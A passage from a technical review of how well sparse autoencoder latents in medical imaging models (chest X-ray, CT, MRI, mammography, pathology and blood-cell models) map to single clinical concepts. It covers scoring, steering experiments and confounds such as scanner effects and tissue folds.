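The middle group's scores are less impressive when compared with the F1 of 0.67 that a judge would get by answering "yes" to every sample, rather than the 0.5 it would get by guessing at random. Recall was consistently higher than precision, which means the judge accepted too many samples when working from the names. Bouzid and colleagues conclude that the names tend to be too general. For example, seventeen low-scoring latents have the same description, a comparison of current and earlier images.

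The best names are far more specific than the usual labels. They include an elevated half of the diaphragm (F1 of 0.97), surgical clips (0.96), small curled drainage catheters (0.95) and signs of chronic obstructive lung disease (0.94). But detection scores alone don't show which latents are clinical, since latents for the word "however" and for notes that someone had reported a finding by telephone also scored around 0.9.

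Bouzid and colleagues counted seven apparent duplicates among the 61 best latents, those with an F1 above 0.85, including two for an elevated diaphragm and two for atelectasis. Latents that mix several conditions were also easy to find. One is named for congestion, an enlarged heart or an effusion, yet its F1 was 0.78.

### A small share, and why the count is uncertain

In these results, some latents closely match clinical concepts, including many that standard label sets leave out. But they are a small minority of the latents with measured scores, and in MAIRA-2 they make up an even smaller share of the latents active at any moment. Bouzid and colleagues list activation counts for 74 latents, chosen mostly for high F1 scores. On average, only one or two of these are among the roughly 256 latents active at a given position in the text. The most active latent overall responds to 99.3% of samples,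 and its name scored only 0.40.

The true share of clear latents could be higher than 1.8%. A latent for a subtle visual pattern can't get a good name from text that never describes the pattern. GPT-4o and the small MedGemma model are weaker than current models, and a judge's mistakes lower a latent's score. Bouzid and colleagues also accidentally reversed the order of the Matryoshka groups, putting the largest first, which they estimate made the latents slightly less interpretable.

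The count may also be too high. The scoring used only strong activations and random non-activating samples, and both choices can make a latent's name seem more accurate than it is. Because the samples are text, a latent that detects the phrase "elevation of the hemidiaphragm" could also score as well as one that detects the elevated diaphragm in the image. This difference is crucial for a radiologist who wants to know whether the model detected the finding in the image.

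Ratings by radiologists could settle part of this, but none of the three teams asked a radiologist to rate latents one by one. Renzulli and colleagues call for validation by medical experts. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), a radiologist refined a list of 11 concepts before training. This helps define the concepts that matter, but it doesn't test whether an existing latent encodes one of them.

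### Changing a latent to change the report

If a latent stands for effusion inside MAIRA-2, strengthening it should add an effusion to the report and leave the rest alone. Bouzid and colleagues tested this by steering. At every position and every writing step, they added the latent's direction d to the decoder's vector h:

h′ = h + 10d

The team also used −10 to suppress the concept. GPT-4o compared the reports with and without steering and scored changes related to the latent's name (on-target) separately from all others (off-target). Any score above 0.1 counted as a change. The team steered 67 latents on 7,906 studies each and deliberately looked for the best candidates, so the results are closer to a best case than an average.

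The best latent changed only its own concept in just 11.3% of studies. The effusion latent changed both its own concept and something else in 27.4%. Across all latents, about 35% of studies showed no change. The latents for rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone notifications caused off-target changes in more than half of the studies and hardly ever affected their own concept.

| Latent and direction | F1 of name | Original report | Steered report |
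|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, strengthened | 0.87 | New opacity, possible pneumonia | Lungs are clear |
| Effusion, strengthened | 0.84 | Opacity at left lung base, no effusion | Small left effusion, possible atelectasis |
| Scoliosis, strengthened | 0.90 | Normal | Calcified lymph nodes, breastbone wires, no scoliosis |
| Pacemaker, suppressed | 0.85 | Pacemaker, mild calcification of the aorta | Pacemaker unchanged, calcification no longer mentioned |

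GPT-4o scored the first example as a perfect on-target change, although the steered report hides a possible pneumonia. An on-target change can therefore still be unsafe. The scoliosis example shows that a latent's name can predict when the latent is active without predicting how it affects the output.

However, off-target changes don't prove that a latent is mixed. Effusion and atelectasis often occur together, so a model that adds one to a report may reasonably add the other. Some original reports contained only a statement that nothing had changed, so any more detailed version counted as a large off-target change. Steering with a strength of 10 at every position is also a crude intervention. Leaving a report unchanged can also be correct, for example when it already describes effusions on both sides. Latents that were active more often tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of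 0.40, which suggests that rarity explains some of the failures.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, identified latents by their effect on errors rather than by name. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on several layers of RadVLM, another model that writes chest X-ray reports. In each layer they planned to steer, they selected about 500 latents whose activation differed between good and bad reports. They set each one to zero while the model wrote 100 reports, and counted the errors with GREEN, an automatic grader.

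Many latents affected different errors in opposite directions. Setting latent 1925 to zero added 0.37 missed findings per report but removed 0.08 location errors. In the same layer, 80 latents each reduced false findings and increased missed ones when set to zero. A latent could produce this pattern just by making reports longer, without encoding several clinical concepts, because longer reports omit fewer findings and have more room for false ones.

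The team then suppressed the latents that seemed harmful and strengthened those that seemed helpful. On the test set, missed findings fell by 654, but false findings rose by 1,112 and total significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. The average GREEN score still improved from 27.7% to 28.8%, because it divides correct findings by correct findings plus errors. Recovering a missed finding removes an error and adds a correct finding, so it changes the score more than one new false finding does.

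The measured effects of individual latents may also be noisy. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that latent 15810 is active on repeated phrases in only 43 of 9,951 studies, yet setting it to zero added 0.30 false findings per report in the test on 100 reports. Setting a latent to zero can't change a report in which it was already inactive. Unless the two figures use different cut-offs for activity, much of the increase must therefore have another cause, such as random variation in how the model writes.

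## What latents encode in CT, MRI and mammography models

Some CT and MRI datasets include outlines of the organs, so researchers can test latents against anatomy as well as reports. Wesp and colleagues did this for single slices from across the body. The *Glyph* team studied whole abdominal CT volumes, for which it also had reports, laboratory results and later diagnoses. In mammography, researchers can check whether a latent is active in the right place by using the boxes radiologists drew around masses and calcifications (small deposits of calcium).

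### Scoring latents by the organs in a slice

Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings from BiomedParse, DINOv3 and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The random copy has learned nothing, so its results show how much of a score comes from the network's design and the images themselves. The 909,873 slices come from 1,844 scans (1,228 CT and 616 MRI) in TotalSegmentator, a public collection with labelled anatomy. Four sets of dictionary sizes and eight sparsity settings make 32 configurations per model. (The paper counts 96 per model, which is what the three models would have in total.)

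To compare configurations, the team gave each latent a score M, the product of coherence C and specificity S:

M = C × S

Coherence measures how well the organ lists agree across the ten slices that activate the latent most strongly. For two lists A and B, the Jaccard similarity is the number of organs in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose slice 1 shows the liver, spleen, stomach and aorta, slice 2 shows the liver, spleen and aorta, and slice 3 shows the liver, right kidney and aorta.

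| Pair | Organs in both | Organs in at least one | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.55. Random slices also share some organs, so the team adjusts for chance. If random slices averaged 0.20, one possible adjustment would be (0.55 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means identical lists.

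Specificity is high when a few organs make up most of the entries in the lists. It is based on entropy, like the measure Renzulli and colleagues used for chest X-rays. The three lists have ten entries in total: three each for the liver and aorta, two for the spleen, and one each for the stomach and right kidney. Their entropy is 2.17 bits. The maximum for the 16 organs in the label set is 4 bits, so specificity is 1 − 2.17/4, or 0.46. M would then be 0.44 × 0.46, or 0.20.

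### Trained and untrained models

The score for a configuration is the average M of its ten highest-scoring latents.

| | DINOv3 | BiomedParse | BiomedParse, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, lowest to highest configuration | 0.356–0.714 | 0.036–0.394 | 0.038–0.202 |
| Share of variance rebuilt | 65–84% | 89–94% | 59–92% |

Every DINOv3 configuration scored higher than the random model's best. BiomedParse's scores overlap with the random model's, so its training clearly improved M only in some configurations. The random model has BiomedParse's architecture, so without an untrained DINOv3, we can't tell how much of DINOv3's score comes from its architecture.

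The random model's embeddings were little use for recognising anatomy, even though the autoencoders could rebuild them. Classifiers using them reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.907 for BiomedParse's original embeddings and 0.912 for DINOv3's. With only ten latents, the chosen autoencoders kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate how much was kept, because random guessing would keep 55%. Counting only the AUC above 0.5, ten latents kept about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

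The team also tested written descriptions of the latents with the highest M. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the judge ranked the correct description first among five for 83 of 100 DINOv3 latents and 70 of 100 BiomedParse latents. A later version extended the test to 250 latents per model.

| Rank of the correct description | DINOv3 | BiomedParse | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
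| First | 170 (68%) | 141 (56%) | 50 (20%) |
| Second | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| Third to fifth | 42 | 65 | 150 |
| Average rank | 1.60 | 1.91 | 3.00 |

The results are well above chance, but they were worse for latents further down the list. If the top 100 latents did equally well in both versions, the correct description came first for only 58% and 47% of the next 150. Together, these 250 latents make up only 3% of a dictionary of 8,192.

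Wesp and colleagues left the random model out of this test because they thought it lacked semantic structure. Including it would have been useful, because automatic judges can give good scores to latents from untrained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, a judge scored their latents about as highly as those from trained models. The random models' latents tended to respond to one word or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. An untrained image model could similarly have a latent for a large bright oval, which a judge might match with "axial CT of the head".

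An autoencoder's latents can score well even if it isn't fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 30% of the latents in a language-model autoencoder scored above 0.7 for their descriptions, even though its encoder stayed at random values.

### What the organ score can miss

M can't distinguish a latent for the liver from one for the spleen if the slices that activate them most strongly show both organs. It also favours body regions with few labelled organs. The hypothetical latents below again use a label set of 16 organs.

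| What activates the latent | Organs in its strongest slices | Coherence | Specificity | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Brain only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liver | The same eight organs every time | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Liver on CT, spleen on MRI | The same eight organs every time | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Metal implants | Different organs each time | Near 0 | Low | Near 0 |

The liver latent is as pure as the brain latent but scores a quarter as high. The third latent mixes two organs and two types of scan, yet scores the same as the liver latent. The implant latent has a single clear meaning but scores close to zero. M therefore measures how consistently a latent picks out a narrow part of the body, which is related to monosemanticity but not the same thing.

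Neighbouring slices from the same patient could raise M as well as the similarity score, and the collection averages 493 slices per scan.

The configuration score averages only the top ten latents, so it is a poor measure of the rest of the dictionary. A dictionary with ten latents at 0.7 and the other 8,182 at zero would score 0.7. Like the best similarity score, this average favours larger dictionaries. The largest ones took five of the six places in the two models' top-three lists.

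The scans contain disease, although Wesp and colleagues list its absence as a limitation. In *TotalSegmentator*, Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022) describe the original 1,204 CT scans as a random sample from routine practice. Of these patients, 645 had a tumour, bleeding, inflammation or another pathology, 404 had none, and the status of 155 was unknown. *nnSAM2* (2025) also describes the enlarged release of 1,228 scans as routine clinical data. The organ score, however, lacks disease labels. A latent for fluid in the abdomen could exist in these dictionaries, but its M would depend only on the organs around the fluid.

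### Mixed abdomen latents and the higher score of DINOv3

One image search gives an example of latents that mix CT and MRI. A language model received the query "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient" and chose latents with matching descriptions. The search then looked for images with a similar activation pattern. For DINOv3, the language model found three latents for abdominal CT, and the search returned matching slices. BiomedParse had no suitable latent for CT alone, so the language model chose latents that mixed CT and MRI, and the search returned chest images.

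A latent for the abdomen on any type of scan could still be monosemantic if the concept is "abdomen". The mixing matters here because the query was for CT. Wesp and colleagues present only this query, and they described only a small, selected part of each dictionary. A purer BiomedParse latent might exist among the latents they did not describe, especially since slices with many organs score low on M.

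DINOv3, a general-purpose model, did better than a biomedical one. Wesp and colleagues suggest that the richness of an embedding matters more than medical training. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) partly supports this. DINOv3 was trained on no medical data, yet it did well in the paper's benchmark on CT and X-ray images, which resemble ordinary photographs in some respects. It did much worse on tissue slides, electron microscopy and PET scans, so its advantage may not carry over to pathology.

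The two models' original embeddings classified anatomy almost equally well, so the amount of anatomical information doesn't explain the gap. DINOv3's embeddings may be easier to divide into narrow latents. In the chosen dictionaries, its median latents were active on fewer images than BiomedParse's at both the general and specific ends. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the chosen BiomedParse dictionary allowed four times as many active latents per image. But DINOv3 also scored higher across the full range of sparsity settings, so the choice of setting can't account for the whole difference in M.

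BiomedParse embeddings also seem to lie closer together. When the team used the full embeddings to find the most similar images, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 for BiomedParse and 0.895 for DINOv3. With a single latent, it fell to 0.929 for BiomedParse and 0.752 for DINOv3. If most embeddings are alike, a few broad directions can rebuild them well, and learning narrow ones improves the autoencoder's reconstructions less. However, the models also differ in architecture, training task, training data and embedding length, and two models are too few to show which difference produced the higher score.

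### Latents from whole abdominal CT scans

*Glyph* avoided the limits of single slices by using Merlin, which turns a whole abdominal CT volume into 2,048 numbers. It trained the autoencoder on scans from Stanford's main hospital, in a cohort of 14,652 patients. The dictionary had room for 8,192 latents, with 40 active per scan, but *Glyph* ended up with only 343 imaging latents. The same method found 3,315 latents in embeddings of the radiology reports, even though the reports are short summaries of the scans.

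Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) also studied Merlin's neurons in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*. For each finding, they selected the ten neurons that best separated scans with and without it, and combined them into a detector. In Merlin, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.839 across 30 abdominal findings. In PILLAR-0, a chest CT model, ten neurons per finding did as well as all 1,152 (AUC 0.798 compared with 0.793).

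Switching off the neurons used to detect one finding in PILLAR-0 lowered that finding's score about 20 times as much as the scores for other findings. The large drop is unsurprising, because a detector that uses only ten neurons has no input left when they are off. The small effect on other findings suggests that different findings depend on largely different neurons. But each finding is still spread over several neurons, and the study didn't test whether any one neuron has a single meaning.

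Some of the imaging latents in *Glyph* are named after a single radiological finding. Latent I65 stands for splenomegaly (an enlarged spleen), I21 for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and I109 for calcium in the wall of the aorta. Others combine findings, such as I25, which covers ascites, widespread swelling and fluid around the lungs, and I106, which covers atherosclerosis (hardened arteries) and disease of the colon.

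The team named and tested latents through radiology reports and never showed the images to the language model.

1. Keep only latents that predict at least one later disease.
2. For each latent, take 20 reports from scans in the top quarter of its positive activations, and 20 from scans where it is inactive or nearly so.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, describe what sets the active group apart.
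4. Give the model this description and 40 shuffled reports from other patients. Tell it that half belong to the active group, and have it sort them.

A latent counts as interpretable if the model sorts at least 75% of the reports correctly. Picking 20 reports at random would reach this level about once in 500 attempts, so luck is not a serious problem. Of the imaging latents that predicted disease, 52.5% met this threshold, compared with 88.6% of latents from the reports themselves.

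A latent could pass this test with more than one meaning, although *Glyph* treats the accuracy as a measure of monosemanticity. The instructions allow the description to join findings with "and" or "or", so a latent that activates for either ascites or splenomegaly could pass if its description names both. Like the test of MAIRA-2's latents, this one uses only strong activations and random inactive cases. *Glyph* acknowledges that some latents could only be described with several findings. The cause could be Merlin's embedding, the autoencoder, or findings that often occur together.

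A latent can have a clear meaning even when the reports give no consistent description of it. They gave none for latent I76, but radiologists who looked at the images that activated it saw severely distended bowel loops full of fluid. Merlin learned from scans paired with reports and diagnosis codes, so a latent could also follow the usual wording for patients with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) without being specific to any one visible sign of it.

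### Predicting disease with a mixed latent

*Glyph* mainly aims to find early signs of disease. The team tested every latent against 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan. Of 48,363 pairs of imaging latents and diagnoses, 2,251 (4.7%) showed a higher risk after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The team then applied the same dictionary, without retraining, to new patients from the same hospital, a community hospital and Mayo Clinic. The table shows the share of associations that replicated.

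| Associations | Same hospital | Community hospital | Mayo Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types of latent (no laboratory latents at Mayo Clinic) | 69.3% | 74.3% | 54.7% |
| Three imaging latents for atherosclerosis and calcium | 96.1% | 98.7% | 93.4% |
| Imaging latent I87 | 95% | 97% | 76% |

These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but they show how well the latents predict diagnoses, not what they represent. I87 predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other latent, but nobody knows exactly what it represents. It correlates with earlier gallbladder removal and, less strongly, with cirrhosis and liver transplants. The team covered parts of 15 scans to see when its activation fell, and the results suggested that it responds to the spleen, liver, duodenum and nearby veins. I87 could represent one unfamiliar pattern or a mixture of several familiar ones.

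A mixed latent can predict disease even if only one of the findings it responds to is linked to that disease. Suppose 4% of patients with an enlarged spleen later develop liver cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else, and surgical clips have no effect on the risk. If a latent is active equally often for an enlarged spleen and for clips, 2.5% of the patients who activate it would develop liver cancer. That is more than twice the 1% rate among everyone else, and the association would replicate at any hospital where the two findings are about as common. But a patient with clips alone would get a misleading warning.

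Even a pure latent can predict a disease only because another condition causes both the disease and the finding that the latent encodes. For example, cirrhosis can lead to both ascites and liver cancer. When the team adjusted for other latents and for patient characteristics such as age and smoking, ascites kept 14 of its 68 associations and splenomegaly kept 30 of its 48. These adjustments help show which associations are independent, but they don't test how many concepts a latent encodes.

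In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on BrainIAC, a brain MRI model, using 13,218 scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. They labelled each latent with the type of variable it correlated with most strongly, such as diagnosis, sex or a risk gene. Before adjusting for age, they could not link any latent to Alzheimer's disease, because every latent correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis. After the adjustment, 122 of the 161 live latents had no specific label. Between 11 and 29 latents per layer also tracked the scanner's manufacturer.

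This labelling assigns each latent at most one category, even if the latent also responds to other things. Nerrise and colleagues also predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease.

| Input to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and risk gene | 0.643 |
| 16 principal components | 0.734 |
| 16 latents, standard TopK autoencoder | 0.737 |
| 16 latents, GeoSAE | 0.746 |

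The principal components predicted the disease almost as well as the latents did, even though they are constructed to capture as much variation as possible, with no preference for single concepts. Applying GeoSAE to an Australian group of patients gave very similar activations (a correlation of 0.97 for the 16 latents), but latents that consistently mix several concepts could produce the same result.

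### Masses and calcifications in mammograms

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to vectors from the last layer of Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and reports. Each vector represents a small part of a mammogram, and the autoencoder has 16,384 latents, eight times the length of each vector. Nakka trained it on vectors from a version of Mammo-CLIP fine-tuned to detect suspicious calcifications, and reused it for masses and for the original model. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, a collection of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients.

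Nakka selected latents for a finding by averaging each latent's activation over all positions in all images with that finding and taking the ten with the highest averages. This method can select latents unrelated to the finding. For example, a latent that averages 0.9 in images both with and without a mass would rank above one that averages 0.3 with a mass and 0 without, although only the second separates the groups. Ranking latents by the difference between the two averages would avoid this.

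Nakka then drew boxes around the most active 5% of each latent's heatmap and compared them with the radiologists' boxes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with a radiologist's box was at least 25% of the total area the two boxes covered. The score, mean average precision, is 1 when every box is correct.

| Finding and model | Best of the ten latents | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Calcification, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.107 |
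| Calcification, original | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Mass, fine-tuned | 0.316 | 0.168 |
| Mass, original | 0.053 | 0.028 |

These scores are low, and three of the ten latents for masses in the fine-tuned model scored zero. The scores also contradict the paper's text, which describes the calcification latents as well aligned with the radiologists' boxes and the mass latents as weakly aligned. That description is based on example heatmaps, in which seven of the ten calcification latents were active in the marked area. A latent can be active inside a box and still fail the overlap test, particularly if the calcifications are much smaller than the highlighted area.

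Fine-tuning improved the scores for both findings, which Nakka attributes to better attention to the relevant tissue. But part of the improvement may come from the autoencoder. It was trained on a fine-tuned model, so its latents may fit the original model less well.

Nakka also switched groups of latents on and off and measured how well the model still detected each finding. In several cases, the model kept almost its original AUC with only the top ten latents for images with the finding and the top ten for images without it. Switching off more than ten per group sharply reduced the AUC. The model's answer therefore depends on a small part of the dictionary. But these tests change many latents at once, so they can't show that any single latent represents a mass or a calcification.

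Latent 13867 became much more active for suspicious calcifications after fine-tuning and was the top latent for that finding. Latent 15699 was strongly active before and after fine-tuning, whether or not calcifications were present, and its heatmap highlighted the background. Nakka concludes that the model still relies partly on confounding features.

The activity of latent 15699 alone doesn't show that the background affects the AUC. The model makes its final prediction with a single linear layer, so a latent with the same average activation in every image would shift every prediction equally and leave the ranking of the images, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. If the latent's average activation varies between images, the background could affect the ranking. Switching off only latent 15699 and measuring the AUC again would show whether it does.

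## What latents encode in pathology and blood-cell models

Pathologists diagnose many diseases by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. The usual stain, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. Immunohistochemistry (IHC) uses antibodies to mark a chosen protein. Software can count the cells in each tile of a digital slide, and newer methods can measure which genes are active there. These cell counts and gene measurements give researchers a more detailed reference for testing latents than chest X-ray labels do.

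### A latent for plasma cells

Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*. They studied PLUTO, a pathology model that turns a tile about 0.06 mm wide into 384 numbers. Most of its neurons mixed several properties. Neuron 27, for example, had higher values for larger cells, rounder cells and a purple background. The team trained an autoencoder with 3,072 latents on 1.1 million tiles. They then used a separate model to count five cell types in tiles from breast, lung and prostate tumours, and looked for the latent that best tracked each count.

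| Cell type | Correlation of the best latent | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cells | 0.70 | 49% |
| Lymphocytes | 0.63 | 40% |
| Macrophages | 0.38 | 14% |
| Cancer cells | 0.37 | 14% |
| Fibroblasts | 0.21 | 4% |

The plasma cell latent, number 1736, had correlations below 0.1 with the other four cell types. The best neuron for plasma cells had a correlation of only 0.29 with them and also correlated with other cell types. Le and colleagues compared the latent and the neuron using the same kind of entropy measure that Renzulli and colleagues used for chest X-rays. Out of a possible five, the latent's entropy was equivalent to about 2.6 equally weighted cell types and the neuron's to 4.5.

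This is good evidence for one latent, but the measure covers only five concepts. A latent that responded to both plasma cells and surgical ink could score just as well. The low correlations for the other cell types don't prove that those latents are mixed, since cancer cells vary so much in appearance that several latents may each respond to only some of them. The counts also came from a model, so counting errors may explain some of the disagreement.

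The plasma cell latent also tracked plasma cells in melanoma and in head and neck cancer, which were not among the three evaluation cancers. A second autoencoder, trained on different slides, had a latent whose activations correlated with those of the first at 0.96. An autoencoder of the same size, applied to a model trained on everyday photographs, had no latents that tracked the cell counts well, so dictionary width alone doesn't explain the result.

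Le and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on each of PLUTO's 12 layers. A distinct plasma cell latent appeared only from layer 10 onward. In earlier layers, the latents that best tracked plasma cells tracked lymphocytes even more closely, perhaps because both have dark nuclei. An autoencoder may therefore fail to separate two cell types because the image model hasn't yet separated them at that layer.

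The team's 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, keeps these findings and still describes the latents as monosemantic biological concepts, but adds that complete monosemanticity will need more work.

### Asking experts what the latents show

Blood smears are a simpler test because each image can be centred on a single cell. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 49,152 latents on patch vectors from 41,906 images of blood cells. More than half of the latents were dead, and only about 2,900 had a high average activation. The team sampled 50 of these for review by a specialist with about 15 years of experience in identifying blood cells.

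The specialist confirmed that the latents captured meaningful features, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 50 did. Some of the published names are specific, such as eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) with large granules. Others combine several features, such as latent 4897, which represents a neutrophil (another white blood cell) "with packed erythrocytes" (red blood cells). Crowded red cells can mean that the smear is thick there. Two other latents share the name "blasts and granulated blasts" (immature cells).

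Dasdelen and colleagues tested whether the latents carried over to other laboratories by applying them, without retraining, to two more collections of blood cells and one of bone marrow cells. The images that activated a latent most strongly showed the same features in each collection. For the eosinophil granule latent, the active patches also covered the granules. These comparisons were visual and included only a few latents, so they don't show how often a latent was active on the wrong cells.

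The team then looked for latents that differed between two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They selected the 50 latents most typical of each subtype and asked experts whether these showed disease-specific features. The experts recognised such features in 32 of the latents for one subtype and 10 for the other. A latent without disease-specific features could still be monosemantic, for example if it represented ordinary neutrophils that were more common in one group of patients.

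*Histoscope* (2026), a tool for examining latents, provides a more direct test of monosemanticity. Two pathologists reviewed panels of images for latents from a colorectal tissue dataset, without knowing how the tool had rated them. They judged 82% of the panels monosemantic, including all 50 that the tool had labelled monosemantic. This result is much more encouraging than those for chest X-rays, but the pathologists judged only the images in each panel, not everything that activates the latent.

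In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists name latents from a much larger dictionary, trained on more than 120 million tiles from 32 types of cancer. The pathologists looked at the tiles that activated each latent most strongly. For subtler latents, they then viewed generated images in which the latent became progressively stronger. Their instructions were to identify a common, dominant pattern, so they could more easily miss a second meaning.

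Reviewing learned latents takes a lot of time. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing the latents with 989 pathology terms. The method rebuilds an image embedding from the text embeddings of a few terms, and a language model uses those terms to describe what separates two groups of slides. The descriptions had an average F1 of 0.50 against reference descriptions, compared with 0.09 for random terms.

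Sparsity was essential in that study. Scoring every term only by its similarity to each tile gave an average F1 of 0.11, because many related but incorrect terms also scored highly. Sparse reconstruction makes related terms compete, but it also made individual terms' scores less accurate on representative tiles. A term's activation therefore may not track what its name describes, even when the name is fixed in advance.

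### Monosemantic but medically useless

Some latents encode artefacts of the slide rather than features of the patient. Le and colleagues found latents for blur, tissue folds, marker ink and leftover brown stain. Any pathologist could recognise and name these, so a latent that responded only to tissue folds would be monosemantic, even though it would carry no information about the disease.

Stain type also affected what the latents encoded. For 47% of latents, the 100 highest-activating tiles were specific to IHC, and for 12% they were specific to H&E. Only 8% had both stains among their top tiles. One IHC latent represented blur, even though blur can occur with any stain.

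A latent of this kind can also predict an outcome. Suppose a hospital uses scanner B mainly for patients with advanced cancer, and 30% of scanner B patients relapse, compared with 20% of scanner A patients. A latent that is active on all images from scanner B and no others would have a single, consistent meaning and would predict relapse. But scanning the same tissue on scanner A would lower the patient's predicted risk. Labeling the latent "scanner B" would at least warn a pathologist, whereas naming it after the tissue in its top images could hide the problem.

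Kim and colleagues deliberately trained a tumour classifier on data in which tissue folds appeared with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds appeared with tumours. The share of tumours it detected fell from 99% to 61%. Setting five latents for tissue folds to zero raised that share to 95% without retraining the classifier. In generated images, the folds disappeared while the surrounding tissue stayed much the same.

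Scanner effects are harder to verify because a person may not be able to see them. Le and colleagues compared images from one scanner model with images from all other models and found almost no difference in the activations of their five cell-type latents in PLUTO's last layer. This doesn't rule out scanner latents elsewhere in the dictionary.

### Suppressing scanner latents before predicting relapse

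Witte and colleagues searched a whole dictionary for scanner-specific latents. They used aligned images of 8,141 spots of prostate tissue, with each spot imaged on two scanners. They trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from the latents' average activations, and treated the latents with the largest weights as scanner-specific.

A large weight can have more than one cause, as three hypothetical latents show.

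| Latent | Glands, scanner A | Glands, scanner B | Background, scanner A | Background, scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glands | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Glands, stronger on scanner B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The classifier could use either of the last two, but only the last represents the scanner itself. Suppressing the second would also remove information about glands. In the examples Witte and colleagues show, scanner-linked latents often highlighted the same tissue on both scanners, which resembles the second case. Some also responded to the background.

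The team then set the latents most typical of scanner B to zero and trained a classifier on images from scanner A to predict relapse within five years. They tested it on images from both scanners and on four other image sets that differed in tissue preparation or scanning. The table gives the average AUC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

| Input to the relapse classifier | Scanners A and B | Four unseen sets |
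|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| All 3,840 latents | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| 256 latents suppressed | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| 3,500 latents suppressed | 69.2 | 62.2 |

The gains were small and not uniform. On "thin", one of the four unseen sets, the AUC fell from 60.5 with the original embedding to 58.6 with 3,500 latents suppressed.

The best result on the unseen sets is also hard to attribute to the removal of scanner information. The ranking runs from the latents most typical of scanner B to those most typical of scanner A, so suppressing the first 3,500 leaves the 340 most typical of scanner A, the scanner that produced the training images. A classifier with only 340 inputs may also generalise better because it is less complex. Suppressing 3,500 latents at random would be a fair comparison.

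Witte and colleagues did use random suppression as a control for another measure, which compares how strongly an embedding's nearest neighbours share a scanner with how strongly they share a relapse outcome. Suppressing scanner-linked latents reduced the scanner's influence relative to the outcome's, whereas random suppression changed little until the team had removed about 1,000 latents, so the ranking does identify scanner information. No pathologist has yet reviewed the latents, so it is unclear which ones represent the scanner and which represent tissue that looks different on each scanner.

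### Using latents to change tissue

Researchers also use latents to test which tissue patterns influence a model's prediction. SCALE, an image-editing method by Qin and colleagues, uses an autoencoder with 12,288 latents trained on 141 million tiles. After SCALE edits a slide, the original classifier evaluates it again. When SCALE edited whole slides from normal towards tumour, the average predicted probability of tumour rose from about 2% to 99% after about 140 tiles had been edited.

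The six pathologists who reviewed SCALE's edits blind also rated its image more plausible than those from two simpler methods in 55 of 60 assessments. One of those methods changed a single latent directly, which often distorted the image or altered other features. SCALE instead moves the embedding towards a typical example of the chosen concept, which can involve many latents at once.

The pathologists' approval is therefore stronger evidence about the finished images than about what individual latents mean. The trouble with changing one latent could come from a direction that mixes concepts, an activation far above the latent's normal range, or the image generator. Kim and colleagues had more success changing single latents in a different dictionary. For example, strengthening a lymphocyte latent added lymphocytes to the image.

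Even so, one of their most influential latents responded to both lymphocytes and tumour cells. It was the second most important latent in a classifier for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Strengthening the latent made both cell types more prominent in the generated images. Its activation also correlated with the expression of a marker gene for B cells, a type of lymphocyte, and of genes linked to metastatic breast cancer. These correlations supported the pathologists' impression that the latent combined the two cell types.

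### Gene expression as an independent check

The BioScore measure, from *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models*, makes this kind of check systematic. It uses 27 tissue sections from 13 organs. Each section has an H&E image and recorded positions of gene transcripts, the molecules that show which genes are active. BioScore uses known marker genes to map where each of 52 cell identities, such as plasma cells or ovarian carcinoma cells, occurs. A board-certified pathologist compared these maps with the tissue images but didn't review the latents.

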